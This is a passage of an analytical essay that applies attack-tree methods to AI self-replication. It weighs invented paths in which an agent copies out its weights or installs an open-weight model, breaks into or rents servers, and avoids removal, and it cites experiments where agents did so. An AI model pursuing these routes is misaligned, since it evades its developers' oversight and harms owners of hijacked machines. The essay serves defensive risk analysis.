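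Two of the five blocking sets may be impractical because they include the open-weight model, and a published model is almost impossible to withdraw. If a good enough open-weight model exists, only three blocking sets remain: {staying in operation}, {intrusion, earnings} and {intrusion, rented servers}. None of them includes copying the weights out, so in the invented tree, a developer that guards its weights perfectly closes one path but leaves two open.

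This result depends on the assumption that an open-weight model can replace the agent's own. Without the open-weight leaf, the tree has a single path, which requires intrusion, copying the weights out, and staying in operation. Preventing any one of the three would block that path, so guarding the weights would be a complete defense.

### Alternatives with something in common

"Get a model" and "get computers" each have two children, one of which requires the agent to break into a system. If the agent cannot do this, its only remaining path is to run an open-weight model on servers it pays for.

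Safety engineers know this problem well. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with two processors, either of which is enough to keep it running. Both use the same power supply, so both stop if it fails. An analyst can see this in the fault tree because the power supply appears under both processors. Other common causes appear in the tree only if someone thinks to add them. For example, a part and its spare may come from the same manufacturer and have the same defect.

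In the replication experiments by Air and colleagues, agents used three different tools to copy the weights from the first machine, and sometimes downloaded them from a public source instead. All four routes delivered the full weights, a very large amount of data, to the target. A defender who watched for that much incoming data might therefore catch any of them, while disabling one tool would achieve little because the other routes would stay open. Air and colleagues caution, however, that large transfers are routine on machines where people work with AI models.

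When the children of an OR node share no leaf that a defender could block, blocking one child mostly moves the attacker to another. Schneier illustrates this with dollar costs for opening the safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the defender pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, threats become the cheapest attack, at $60,000. He makes the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. He compares longer keys to driving an enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, because an attacker could record what users typed instead.

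### Counting routes

The number of paths is not a reliable measure of danger because it depends heavily on how finely the analyst has divided the leaves. If "copying the weights out" became an OR node with three copying tools beneath it, the invented tree would have five paths instead of three, although replication would be no easier. The number of blocking sets would still be five, but one of them would have to include all three tools. Mauw and Oostdijk give a tree for getting a free lunch that has three methods at the top but six attacks in total, partly because a diner can leave without paying either by climbing out of the bathroom window or by running.

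Vesely and colleagues call the level at which an analyst stops dividing the "limit of resolution". An engineer studying a telephone could divide it into screws, or in principle into atoms. They advise choosing the limit to suit the purpose of the analysis and, if the analysis will calculate probabilities, stopping where data on failures are available. In a replication tree, it might be reasonable to divide a step if some defense would affect one of the smaller steps and not the others. Three copying tools would then have separate leaves if a defender might disable them one at a time, but share a single leaf if the defender monitors only the amount of data.

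Ignoring a path because it is long is also risky in an attack tree. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, fault-tree analysts can often ignore cut sets with many components, because so many parts are unlikely to fail together. An agent, however, takes its steps on purpose. In the invented tree, the longest path is the only one without intrusion, so an agent that is good at earning money but bad at breaking in would need it.

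### Substitutes that work less well

An OR node treats its children as interchangeable, so once the agent has a model, the rest of the tree is the same whether that model is its own or an open-weight one. The experiments by Air and colleagues suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the open-weight model Qwen in place of itself in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 19% when the same Qwen model was the attacker.

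The comparison is not quite fair, because Claude did the whole job as one agent, while Qwen handed the copying to a second agent and many of Qwen's runs failed at that point. But Qwen was already behind before the handover. It gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, compared with 97% for Claude.

A strong agent that replaces itself in this way therefore leaves a weaker one behind. The path {open-weight model, intrusion, staying in operation} doesn't show which of the two breaks in, because the formal definition leaves out the order of the steps. If the strong agent breaks in first and then installs the substitute, the substitute only has to stay in operation. But if the substitute later has to move to another machine, it must break in with its own, lower ability.

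A substitute can also make other steps easier. The Qwen model that Claude installed needs two large processors, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller Qwen model needs only one, so it is much cheaper to run on rented hardware. In their tests, the smaller model replicated in 33% of runs, more often than the larger one, though the two used different agent software. The most capable models may need far more hardware than either. By switching to a small model, an agent might lose some skill at intrusion but have many more computers to choose from.

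To deal with this, the invented tree includes a leaf for a "good enough" open-weight model, but what counts as good enough depends on the path. On one path the model has to earn enough money to keep itself running, and on another it has to keep control of a machine whose owner wants it back. A model could easily manage one and not the other, yet the tree has a single leaf for both. More flexible numbers on the leaves would not by themselves remove the problem. Even in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), an attack either reaches a node or does not.

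One remedy is to split the leaves that the choice of model affects. The analyst could replace "staying in operation" with two leaves, one for a copy that runs the agent's own weights and one for a copy that runs a substitute, and give each its own value. The defender would then formally have to prevent both, so staying in operation would no longer be a blocking set of one leaf. In practice, the same monitoring might well catch either version. The tree also grows quickly if intrusion and earnings must be split too.

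The other remedy is to use nodes with more than two states. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an extension of fault trees in which a component can be working, degraded or failed, and a table gives the probability of each result for every combination of states. "Get a model" could then have three states: the agent's own weights, a weaker substitute, or no model. Each added state makes the tables larger, and the analyst has to fill them in. For replication, the analyst would need to know how often a copy running a substitute survives for a month compared with one running the original weights.

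## What a path costs

The three paths through the invented tree reach the same goal, but some may be much harder for an agent than others. One way to compare them is to put a price on each leaf. Suppose the leaves cost the following amounts, which are as invented as the tree:

| Leaf | Cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Intrusion | 8 |
| Copying the weights out | 2 |
| A good enough open-weight model | 4 |
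| Earnings | 5 |
| Rented servers | 2 |
| Staying in operation | 3 |

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but the agent would still have to get it working with its own software and notes, hence the 4. Adding up the leaves gives each path a total:

- stealing the weights and hijacking computers (intrusion, copying the weights out, staying in operation) costs 13
- downloading a model and paying for servers (open-weight model, earnings, rented servers, staying in operation) costs 14
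- downloading a model and hijacking computers (open-weight model, intrusion, staying in operation) costs 15

These totals assume that every step works the first time, since an agent that has to retry a step pays for it again.

### The upward rule

Listing every path in a large tree is slow, so analysts usually calculate the cost of each node instead, working up from the leaves. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children's costs. A single pass through the tree gives the cost of the root, however many paths there are.

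In the invented tree, taking the agent's own weights costs 8 + 2 = 10 and using an open-weight model costs 4, so "get a model to run" costs 4. Paying for computers costs 5 + 2 = 7 and intrusion costs 8, so "get computers" costs 7. Adding 3 for staying in operation gives the root a cost of 14, which is too high because one of the paths costs only 13.

The error arises because both branches share the intrusion leaf. Intrusion is a reusable ability here, so its cost of 8 should count only once, but the upward rule calculates each branch separately and counts it in both. The total for stealing the weights and hijacking computers this way therefore comes to 21 instead of 13. Because intrusion is the higher-cost choice in each branch taken alone, the rule selects the path that costs 14.

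When leaves are shared, this kind of error can only overstate an attack's cost, because counting a leaf twice never lowers the total. A defender trying to show that the attack is beyond any agent's means could therefore reach that conclusion wrongly. If every break-in were separate work, however, 21 would be the correct cost, and the answer of 14 would also be correct.

### Which values can pass upward

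Cost is only one of the values an analyst might want to pass up a tree. *Attack Trees* had already used several, and Mauw and Oostdijk worked out what they need to have in common. The main condition is that the operation for AND nodes must distribute over the operation for OR nodes. For costs, this means that

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

Here x might be the cost of staying in operation, and y and z the costs of two ways to get computers. An analyst can add x to the smaller of y and z, or add x to each and take the smaller total, and the result is the same. An analyst applying the rule can therefore discard the more expensive child of an OR node before knowing what the rest of the attack will cost.

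Their counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack. It looks like the same calculation with the operations swapped. Blocking an AND node costs as much as blocking its cheapest child, while blocking an OR node costs the sum of blocking each of its children.

Suppose a copy must stay in operation and must also have computers, which it can rent or hijack. A defender would have to spend 5 to shut the copy down, 3 to close the rental route, or 4 to close the hijacking route. Closing both routes to computers costs 7, so the defender does better to spend 5 on shutting the copy down. The splitting rule can redraw the same tree as two complete attacks, one with rented computers and one with hijacked ones. Choosing the cheapest defense against each attack separately then costs 3 for the rental attack and 4 for the hijacking attack, or 7 in total instead of 5.

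The two drawings contain the same attacks but lead to different costs, 5 and 7, because min(5, 3 + 4) is not equal to min(5, 3) + min(5, 4). A value that depends on how the steps are grouped can't be a property of the attacks. The more useful answer is 5, since one purchase blocks both attacks, and pricing the attacks one at a time misses that. An analyst can avoid the problem by adding up the cost of each blocking set and taking the cheapest.

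Distributivity is enough if the tree has no shared leaves, or if a shared leaf counts each time it is used. If a leaf counts only once per attack, Mauw and Oostdijk also require that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Addition doesn't meet this requirement, because 8 + 8 is 16, which is why the calculation for the invented tree went wrong.

The skill an attack requires is that of its hardest step, so an AND node takes the maximum of its children's values and an OR node takes the minimum. Counting a shared step twice doesn't change the result, because an attacker who needs a skill of 4 for two steps still needs only a skill of 4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that calculating values from the leaves upward gives the right answer even with shared leaves, provided that the value has this property and that adding steps to an attack never improves its value. The minimum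 skill for an attack meets both conditions. So does whether an attack is possible, which is why Schneier's procedure for the safe would still work if two branches shared a step.

### Finding the cheapest path with shared leaves

When leaves are shared, the best choice in one branch can depend on the choices in all the others. The NP-hardness proof by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues relates the calculation to satisfiability, the logic problem of deciding whether a set of switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names several switch positions, and at least one of them must hold.

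Such a puzzle can be turned into an attack tree. Every switch gets two leaves, "on" and "off", and each leaf costs $1. The root requires at least one position for every switch and also requires every condition to be met. Each condition is an OR node over the positions that would meet it. With twenty switches, no attack can cost less than $20. An attack costs exactly $20 only if it uses one position per switch and meets every condition, so anyone who can find the cheapest attack can also solve the puzzle. A method that quickly found the cheapest attack in every tree would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows of such a method.

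In practice, analysts often use a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The diagram takes the leaves in a fixed order and asks whether the attacker performs each one. For the invented tree, it makes sense to ask about intrusion first:

- If the agent performs intrusion, it has computers. It still needs a model, for which copying the weights out (2) is cheaper than an open-weight model (4), and it must stay in operation (3). The total is 8 + 2 + 3 = 13.
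- If the agent does not perform intrusion, it has to download a model, earn money, rent servers and stay in operation. The total is 4 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 14.

The lower total, 13, is correct. The method counts the shared leaf only once because that leaf comes before the branches divide. The diagram also merges questions that lead to the same continuation. For example, both halves of this diagram end with the same question about staying in operation. The diagram has seven questions in all, whereas the six leaves have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations.

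In the worst case, the diagram still grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard, although Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues report that these diagrams are often small in practice. An analyst can reduce the work further by finding parts of the tree that share no nodes with the rest. For example, earnings and rented servers appear only under "pay for them", so a single leaf costing 7 can replace that node and everything under it.

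An analyst can also use the same diagram to rank the few cheapest attacks. This helps when the prices are guesses, because a difference of $1,000 between two paths then means very little. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also show that an analyst who knows only a range for each leaf can run the calculation twice, once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. If intrusion might cost anything from 6 to 12 and the other prices are certain, the cheapest path costs between 11 and 14. Once intrusion costs more than 9, the cheapest path becomes downloading a model and paying for servers.

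### More than one unit

An attacker may care about time or about the chance that somebody notices, as well as money. Suppose that intrusion takes the agent ten days, copying the weights out two, setting up an open-weight model one, earning enough money thirty, and renting servers one. Suppose also that each step has a rating from 1 to 5 for how conspicuous it is, and that a path takes the rating of its most conspicuous step. The paths might then compare like this:

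| Path | Money | Days before the copy runs | Most conspicuous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights and hijack computers | $13,000 | 12 | 5 |
| Download a model and pay for servers | $14,000 | 32 | 3 |
| Download a model and hijack computers | $15,000 | 11 | 4 |

None of the three paths is best on every measure. Stealing the weights is cheapest, paying for servers is least conspicuous, and downloading a model and hijacking computers is fastest by a day. A path is "dominated" if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The paths that are not dominated form the Pareto front, which here includes all three. If the agent did not care about being noticed, paying for servers would be dominated by stealing the weights, which is both cheaper and faster.

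*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) uses the Pareto front to find the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. In its example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 and does $200,000 of damage, while forcing the door costs 2 and does only $10,000, so forcing the door alone is dominated. Forcing the door and planting a bomb costs 5 in total and does $310,000 of damage. With a budget of 4, the attacker does best by combining the cyberattack with forcing the door, which does $210,000 of damage.

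Damage from failed attacks also counts. Thieves who blow up a cash machine but get no money have still wrecked the machine. Similarly, an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers but failed to start a copy of itself would still have done harm. The cost of reaching the root of the tree does not include this harm.

To find a front, an analyst can pass a list of undominated options up the tree instead of a single number. The analyst can also weigh the defender's budget against the attacker's, as *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* does (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025). But a front doesn't rank the paths on it, and each extra unit of measurement tends to add more paths. With enough units, almost every path is on the front, and the analyst has to decide what the attacker cares about.

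### What an agent pays

Dollars are a less natural unit for an AI agent than for a burglar who has to buy tools, because much of what the agent spends is computing, and someone else may pay for it. The developer pays for every attempt while the agent runs on the developer's machines, and the owner of a hijacked machine pays once the agent runs there. The $8,000 for intrusion might therefore be a fair estimate of the resources involved and still not limit the agent at all.

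Money still matters when the agent must pay someone who can refuse, such as a company that rents out servers. Even then, the rule for passing costs up the tree is awkward, because it treats "earnings" only as an expense of 5 and leaves out the income, which is the purpose of the step. An agent that earns more than it spends could afford the next copy more easily than the previous one.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a broader idea of cost in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They count the time, effort and knowledge a stage of an attack requires, and how easily the attacker can repeat it against many targets. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on great skill. To track this, they propose a "basket" of typical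 attacks, similar to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They chose seven types of attack to represent the rest, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They admit that measuring the cost of a stage is subjective, and they relied partly on experts' estimates of relative costs.

They advise concentrating on bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most. This makes sense for a chain of required stages, where the most expensive one accounts for most of the total. When there are alternative paths, lowering the cost of one stage can also matter because it can change which path is cheapest. If the cost of earning money fell from 5 to 2 in the invented tree, paying for servers would cost 11 in total and become the cheapest path, although intrusion would be no easier to prevent.

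An agent that can run copies of itself can also use more computing power to save time. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues calculate the time an AND node takes by adding its children's times if the attacker works through them in sequence, or by taking the longest if the attacker does them all at once. Running several copies would make the second rule more realistic, but only for steps that don't depend on each other. For example, an agent can set up an open-weight model while it earns money, but it has to earn the money before it can rent servers with it. Ten copies might also earn in three days what one copy earns in thirty, using about the same amount of computing in total.

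The supply of computing therefore limits how far replication can go, though the limit may be generous for small models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate from the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The estimate covers all AI agents, and presumably nearly all of them would be doing what somebody asked, but it suggests that running many copies of a modest model doesn't take an exceptional amount of computing.

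Reuse reduces costs further. Suppose that $7,000 of the $8,000 for intrusion is spent on finding a method that works, and $1,000 on using it against a particular machine. The first copy still costs $13,000. Each later copy needs no new method, and the agent already has the weights, so the only costs are $1,000 for the break-in and $3,000 for staying in operation. Ten copies cost $49,000, compared with $130,000 if each had to start from nothing. A tree whose root is one surviving copy is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a population. However, administrators may fix the weakness that the method exploits, which would end the saving.

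### Prices that fall

Epoch AI estimates that the price of getting a given score from an AI system on a set of tests falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost $0.0004. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

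Other estimates also show steep declines but vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen rapidly on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The earlier results it cites range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics exam to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

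The effect on an attack tree depends on how much of each leaf's cost is for running an AI model. If that accounted for $6,000 of the $8,000 for intrusion, a 13-fold fall in price over a year would reduce that part to about $460 and the whole leaf to about $2,500. Stealing the weights and hijacking computers would then cost about $7,500, while paying for servers would still cost $14,000 if none of its leaves became cheaper. The gap between the two paths would grow from $1,000 to $6,500, even though the tree's structure stayed the same.

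That calculation is probably too simple. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader commented on their article that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and supporting software, and expected its price to fall much more slowly. An intrusion is closer to open-ended work than to an exam question. Defenders can buy the cheaper AI too, so intrusions may require more skill even as the price of any given level of skill falls. Still, a tree with 2024 prices would be of little use for judging what an agent could afford now.

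### Attacker profiles

A single estimate of the time or money a step takes combines facts about the target with facts about the attacker. Lenin, Willemson and Sari argue in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees* that this makes estimates unreliable and hard to update. For instance, the time a break-in takes depends on how well the system is protected and how skilled the intruder is. If an analyst has combined the two into "ten days", it is unclear how to revise that estimate when only one of them changes.

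Each leaf is a step with a cost, a difficulty and a minimum time. A separate attacker profile records a budget, a level of skill and the time available. An attack is feasible for that attacker if the budget covers the total cost of its steps and the attacker has enough skill and time for every step. The analyst then removes whatever the attacker cannot do, which may include whole branches. Without a profile, the tree in effect describes an attacker who can do everything in it.

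In the invented tree, an agent with $14,500 that lacks the skill for intrusion has only one path, which is to download a model and pay for servers. A highly skilled agent with $13,500 can only steal the weights and hijack computers. A defender who expected only the unskilled agent would watch the server market and miss the skilled one.

Profiles suit AI agents because the attacker changes often. When a developer releases a stronger model, an analyst can write a new profile without changing the difficulty of each step. A single skill level is too coarse for agents that are good at some tasks and poor at others, but a profile can have any number of properties, so it could rate earning money and breaking into systems separately. The time check would also need to change. Lenin and colleagues compare the available time with the time each step takes, which assumes that the attacker starts all the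 steps at once, and an agent often can't do that.

Cost is harder to assign to either the step or the agent alone. Lenin and colleagues treat it as a property of the step, which is reasonable for the rent on a server. But a stronger agent may need fewer attempts and less computing to complete the same intrusion, so part of that step's cost depends on the agent. An analyst could record the amount of work a step requires at a given level of skill, and put the price of that work in the agent's profile. An agent with a budget of $2,000 cannot afford any path through the invented tree. If every cost in the tree fell 13-fold, the cheapest path would cost $1,000, and the agent could afford it.

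## How probabilities combine, and when the sums go wrong

Being able to afford a path does not get an agent to the end of it, because any step can fail. To estimate how likely the agent is to reach the root, an analyst gives each leaf a probability, the chance that the step succeeds if the agent attempts it. Two rules then give the probability of every node above:

- For an AND node, multiply the children's probabilities.
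- For an OR node, multiply the children's chances of failure and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose an agent has two ways to get something, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent gets it with probability 0.7. The rules are correct only if the children are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another.

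For the invented tree, suppose the probabilities are these:

| Leaf | Probability |
|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.3 |
| Copying the weights out | 0.5 |
| A good enough open-weight model | 0.4 |
| Earnings | 0.5 |
| Rented servers | 0.8 |
| Staying in operation | 0.5 |

### The upward rule and the exact answer

Working upward from the leaves gives:

- taking the agent's own weights: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- getting a model: 1 − (0.85 × 0.6) = 0.49
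- paying for computers: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- getting computers: 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58
- the root: 0.49 × 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.142

The result is too low, again because of the shared intrusion leaf. The agent does have a 0.49 chance of getting a model and a 0.58 chance of getting computers, but multiplying the two treats them as independent, and a successful intrusion helps with both. When the agent gets a model, it also gets computers about 66% of the time, rather than 58%.

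The remedy is to split the calculation on whether intrusion succeeds, much as the binary decision diagram did for costs:

- If intrusion succeeds (probability 0.3), the agent has computers. It gets a model with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7 and stays in operation with probability 0.5, so it reaches the root with probability 0.35.
- If intrusion fails (probability 0.7), the agent has to download a model and pay for servers. It reaches the root with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

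Weighting the two cases gives the exact probability, 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.161. Each additional shared leaf can double the number of cases.

Unlike the error for costs, this error can make the result too low or too high. Here the two branches meet at an AND node, so the upward rule gives too low a probability of replication. If two ways of getting computers under an OR node both consisted of the same intrusion, the rule would give a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51, when the true probability is only 0.3.

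Adding the probabilities of the three paths does not work either. Their sum, 0.075 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.215, counts outcomes more than once when two or three paths are open at the same time.

*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) distinguishes the total probability from the probability of the most likely single attack. In its example, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by a cryptographic attack whose two steps have a joint probability of 0.0095. The total is 0.079, barely higher than the probability of stealing the notebook. In the invented tree, the most likely path is to download a model and pay for servers, but its probability of 0.08 is only half of the total because the other two paths are nearly as likely.

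The lower figure suits an agent that picks one route and keeps to it. The total suits an agent that attempts every leaf. At the earlier prices, attempting every leaf would cost $24,000, while the most likely path alone would cost $14,000. An agent that switches routes after seeing what failed fits neither description well.

Calculating a total probability also takes different arithmetic from calculating a total cost. In the framework of Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, each leaf has two values, one for when the step happens and one for when it doesn't. A step the attacker skips costs nothing, so the second value is zero for costs and the analyst can ignore it. For probabilities, an intrusion that succeeds with probability 0.3 fails with probability 0.7, and the total has to include both.

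### Which leaf matters most

One way to rank the leaves is to block each in turn, setting its probability to 0, and recalculate the probability at the root. Setting each leaf's probability to 1 instead shows where an improvement in the agent's abilities would matter most.

| Leaf | Root if the leaf is blocked | Root if the leaf is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | 0 | 0.322 |
| A good enough open-weight model | 0.075 | 0.290 |
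| Intrusion | 0.080 | 0.350 |
| Earnings | 0.105 | 0.217 |
| Rented servers | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Copying the weights out | 0.116 | 0.206 |

Blocking "staying in operation" again helps most and guarding the weights helps least, but small changes in the estimates can change the order in between. Blocking the open-weight model, if that were possible, looks slightly better than blocking intrusion, but would look slightly worse if the chance of intrusion were 0.33 instead of 0.3.

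Intrusion ranks first in the second column, so a developer might choose it as the ability to test most often, even though a defender who can apply only one measure would do better to direct it at the AI system's ability to stay in operation.

These rankings are based on one leaf at a time, but the value of a defense depends on what the defender has already blocked. Stopping the agent from earning money lowers the root probability from 0.161 to 0.105, a reduction of 0.056. If the defender has already blocked intrusion, stopping earnings lowers the root probability from 0.08 to zero.

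The effect of a partial defense is easy to work out, because the root's probability changes linearly with the probability of any one leaf. Eliminating the chance of intrusion would lower the root from 0.161 to 0.08, so halving that chance lowers the root half as far, to about 0.12.

### Causes that steps have in common

The tree doesn't show general capability, an obvious common cause of an AI agent's success at different steps. An agent that is good at planning and recovering from errors is likely to be better at breaking into systems, earning money and avoiding removal.

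Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent succeeds at any step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1, so the average for each step is 0.5. If a goal requires four steps, treating them as independent gives 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 0.33, more than five times as high. If any one of the four steps is enough, the independent calculation gives 0.94 but the correct figure is 0.67, because a weak agent usually fails at all four.

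A common cause therefore makes a chain of requirements more likely to succeed and a set of alternatives less likely to. A replication tree contains both, so the overall effect depends on its structure. In the invented tree, suppose a strong agent has a 0.5 chance of intrusion and a 0.8 chance of success at each of copying the weights, earning enough and staying in operation. For a weak agent, these chances are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages match the original table, and the other two leaves are unchanged. A strong agent then reaches the root with probability 0.45 and a weak one with probability 0.02. The average is 0.24, about 50% higher than the 0.161 from independent leaves.

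According to one US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document, an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to how much a deficiency at a nuclear plant matters. In another document, the NRC identifies groups of components that are likely to fail together, but warns that uncertainties in modelling such failures could lead analysts to overestimate the potential for them.

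Layers of defense have the same weakness. Two independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts let 1% through. If the same skill defeats both, up to 10% can get through, at which point the second safeguard adds nothing.

### Dice rolls and unanswered questions

Either some published open-weight model can keep itself running for a month or none can, so the 0.4 probability on the open-weight leaf reflects the analyst's lack of knowledge. Whether an attempted break-in succeeds on a given day is more a matter of chance. NRC guidance on risk models uses the term "epistemic" for uncertainty from lack of knowledge and "aleatory" for uncertainty from randomness.

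For a single agent, the distinction does not change the total. The root has a probability of 0.29 if a good enough model exists and 0.075 if not. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.161 again.

The two kinds of uncertainty give different results when there are many agents. Suppose ten agents each try once, and their other steps are independent. If every agent had its own 0.4 chance of finding a good enough model, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds would be 0.83. But a good enough model exists either for all ten or for none. If one exists, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 0.97, and if none exists it is 0.54. Weighted by the 0.4 chance that one exists, the average is 0.71. In the long run, either 29% or 7.5% of attempts will succeed, rather than 16.1%.

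Defenders can also respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. They can answer a question of fact by testing open-weight models before any agent tries to use one, and the answer then applies to every agent until somebody publishes a better model. Further study of a random step improves the estimate of how often it succeeds, but does not determine whether the next attempt will succeed. In the earlier example, the uncertainty about whether the agent is strong or weak is also mostly ignorance, since a particular agent's abilities are already set.

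*ThreatForest* (2026) uses language models to draft attack trees and ordinary code to calculate the probabilities. It assumes that every precondition holds, giving each a probability of 1. This makes sense if someone has checked the preconditions or if the analyst wants the worst case. In the invented tree, it would raise the root's probability from 0.161 to 0.29, and a reader unaware of the assumption could mistake the higher figure for an estimate.

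### Ranges in place of single numbers

A leaf value of 0.3 usually looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents software that accepts estimates with two additional numbers, ε and δ. An estimate is "probably approximately correct" if it lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, an estimate of 0.3 with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 means that the true value is between 0.25 and 0.35, with at least 95% confidence.

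The software passes both numbers up the tree. For an AND node whose children have probabilities x₁ and x₂, the new margin is

x₁·ε₂ + x₂·ε₁ + ε₁·ε₂

If two required steps each have an estimated probability of success of 0.5, with a margin of error of 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.25 with a margin of 0.11. The margin barely grows in absolute terms, but it rises from a fifth of the estimate to nearly half. Confidence also falls, because the margin at the root is guaranteed only if every leaf is within its own margin.

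Dorfhuber and colleagues work through an attack on a digital power meter. The attacker must get login details from any of three sources and enter them successfully, and the attack fails if the owner has installed an extra authentication step. With exact leaf values, the attack succeeds about 46% of the time. They then estimated each of the five leaf values from 1,000 simulated trials, with margins of about three percentage points or less at 95% confidence. Combining these estimates gave a success probability of 45.65% at the root, with a range from about 34% to 58%. The confidence level for that range was only about 77%, which is 0.95 to the fifth power.

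Larger trees are more likely to have at least one leaf outside its margin. With sixteen leaves, each with a 5% chance of being outside, that probability is 56%. The range at the root may still contain the true value, since errors can cancel, but the guarantee is very weak. With a 1% chance per leaf, the figure is 15%. Dorfhuber and colleagues conclude that reliable data on the leaves are crucial, but running 1,000 trials of each step is hard when an agent's attempts take hours.

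Suppose that each leaf probability in the invented tree could be 0.1 higher or lower than stated. Calculating with all the low values and then with all the high ones, as for costs, gives a root probability between 0.07 and 0.29. Fairly modest doubts about each step therefore produce a fourfold range in the result.

A range of this kind covers only part of what could be wrong. NRC guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about the model's parameters, about the model itself, and about its completeness. The margins in QuADTool concern the parameters. Whether a gate should be an AND or an OR, and whether the leaves are independent, are uncertainties about the model. QuADTool's bottom-up calculation assumes independence and allows each leaf to appear only once. An analyst who ignored this and entered intrusion as two unrelated leaves would get a range around 0.142, which is the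 wrong figure. Completeness concerns routes missing from the tree, and no margin on the existing leaves can account for those.

Some analysts don't assign probabilities. Barrett and Baum used only true and false values in their model of AI catastrophe because many of its parameters were highly uncertain, and quantifying them rigorously would have required much more research. Their tree therefore can't show whether a combination of failures is likely enough to worry about.

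### The multiple-stage fallacy

A more general objection to long lists of requirements is that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a reasonable-looking probability and multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

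The objection combines several possible mistakes. The forecaster may estimate a stage's probability as it looks today instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, and the product of six of those is very small. Some stages may be optional. For example, Trump won enough delegates that the contested convention in Silver's last stage never took place. A sceptic also has a motive to add more stages.

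Security methods can prescribe middling probabilities. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating the security of a system's design, assigns a probability of 0.5 to any attack step of "moderate" likelihood. An attack that requires six moderate steps then has a probability of 1 in 64. Splitting two of those steps in half and rating each half moderate would lower the probability to 1 in 256, though the attack would be no harder.

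Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of this kind to estimate the probability that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a much larger question than replication. Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before, and their product is about 5%. Carlsmith called this a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and found that the result ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

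Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that much of Carlsmith's result came from the form of his argument. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50% will end up near 1.5% (1 in 64) with six steps that must all hold, and near 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Using his own estimates, Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Carlsmith's three-premise version still came to about 5%, but this is a weak test of the objection because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent.

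Conditional estimates answer much of this. A commenter on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* pointed out that the multiplication itself is always valid:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

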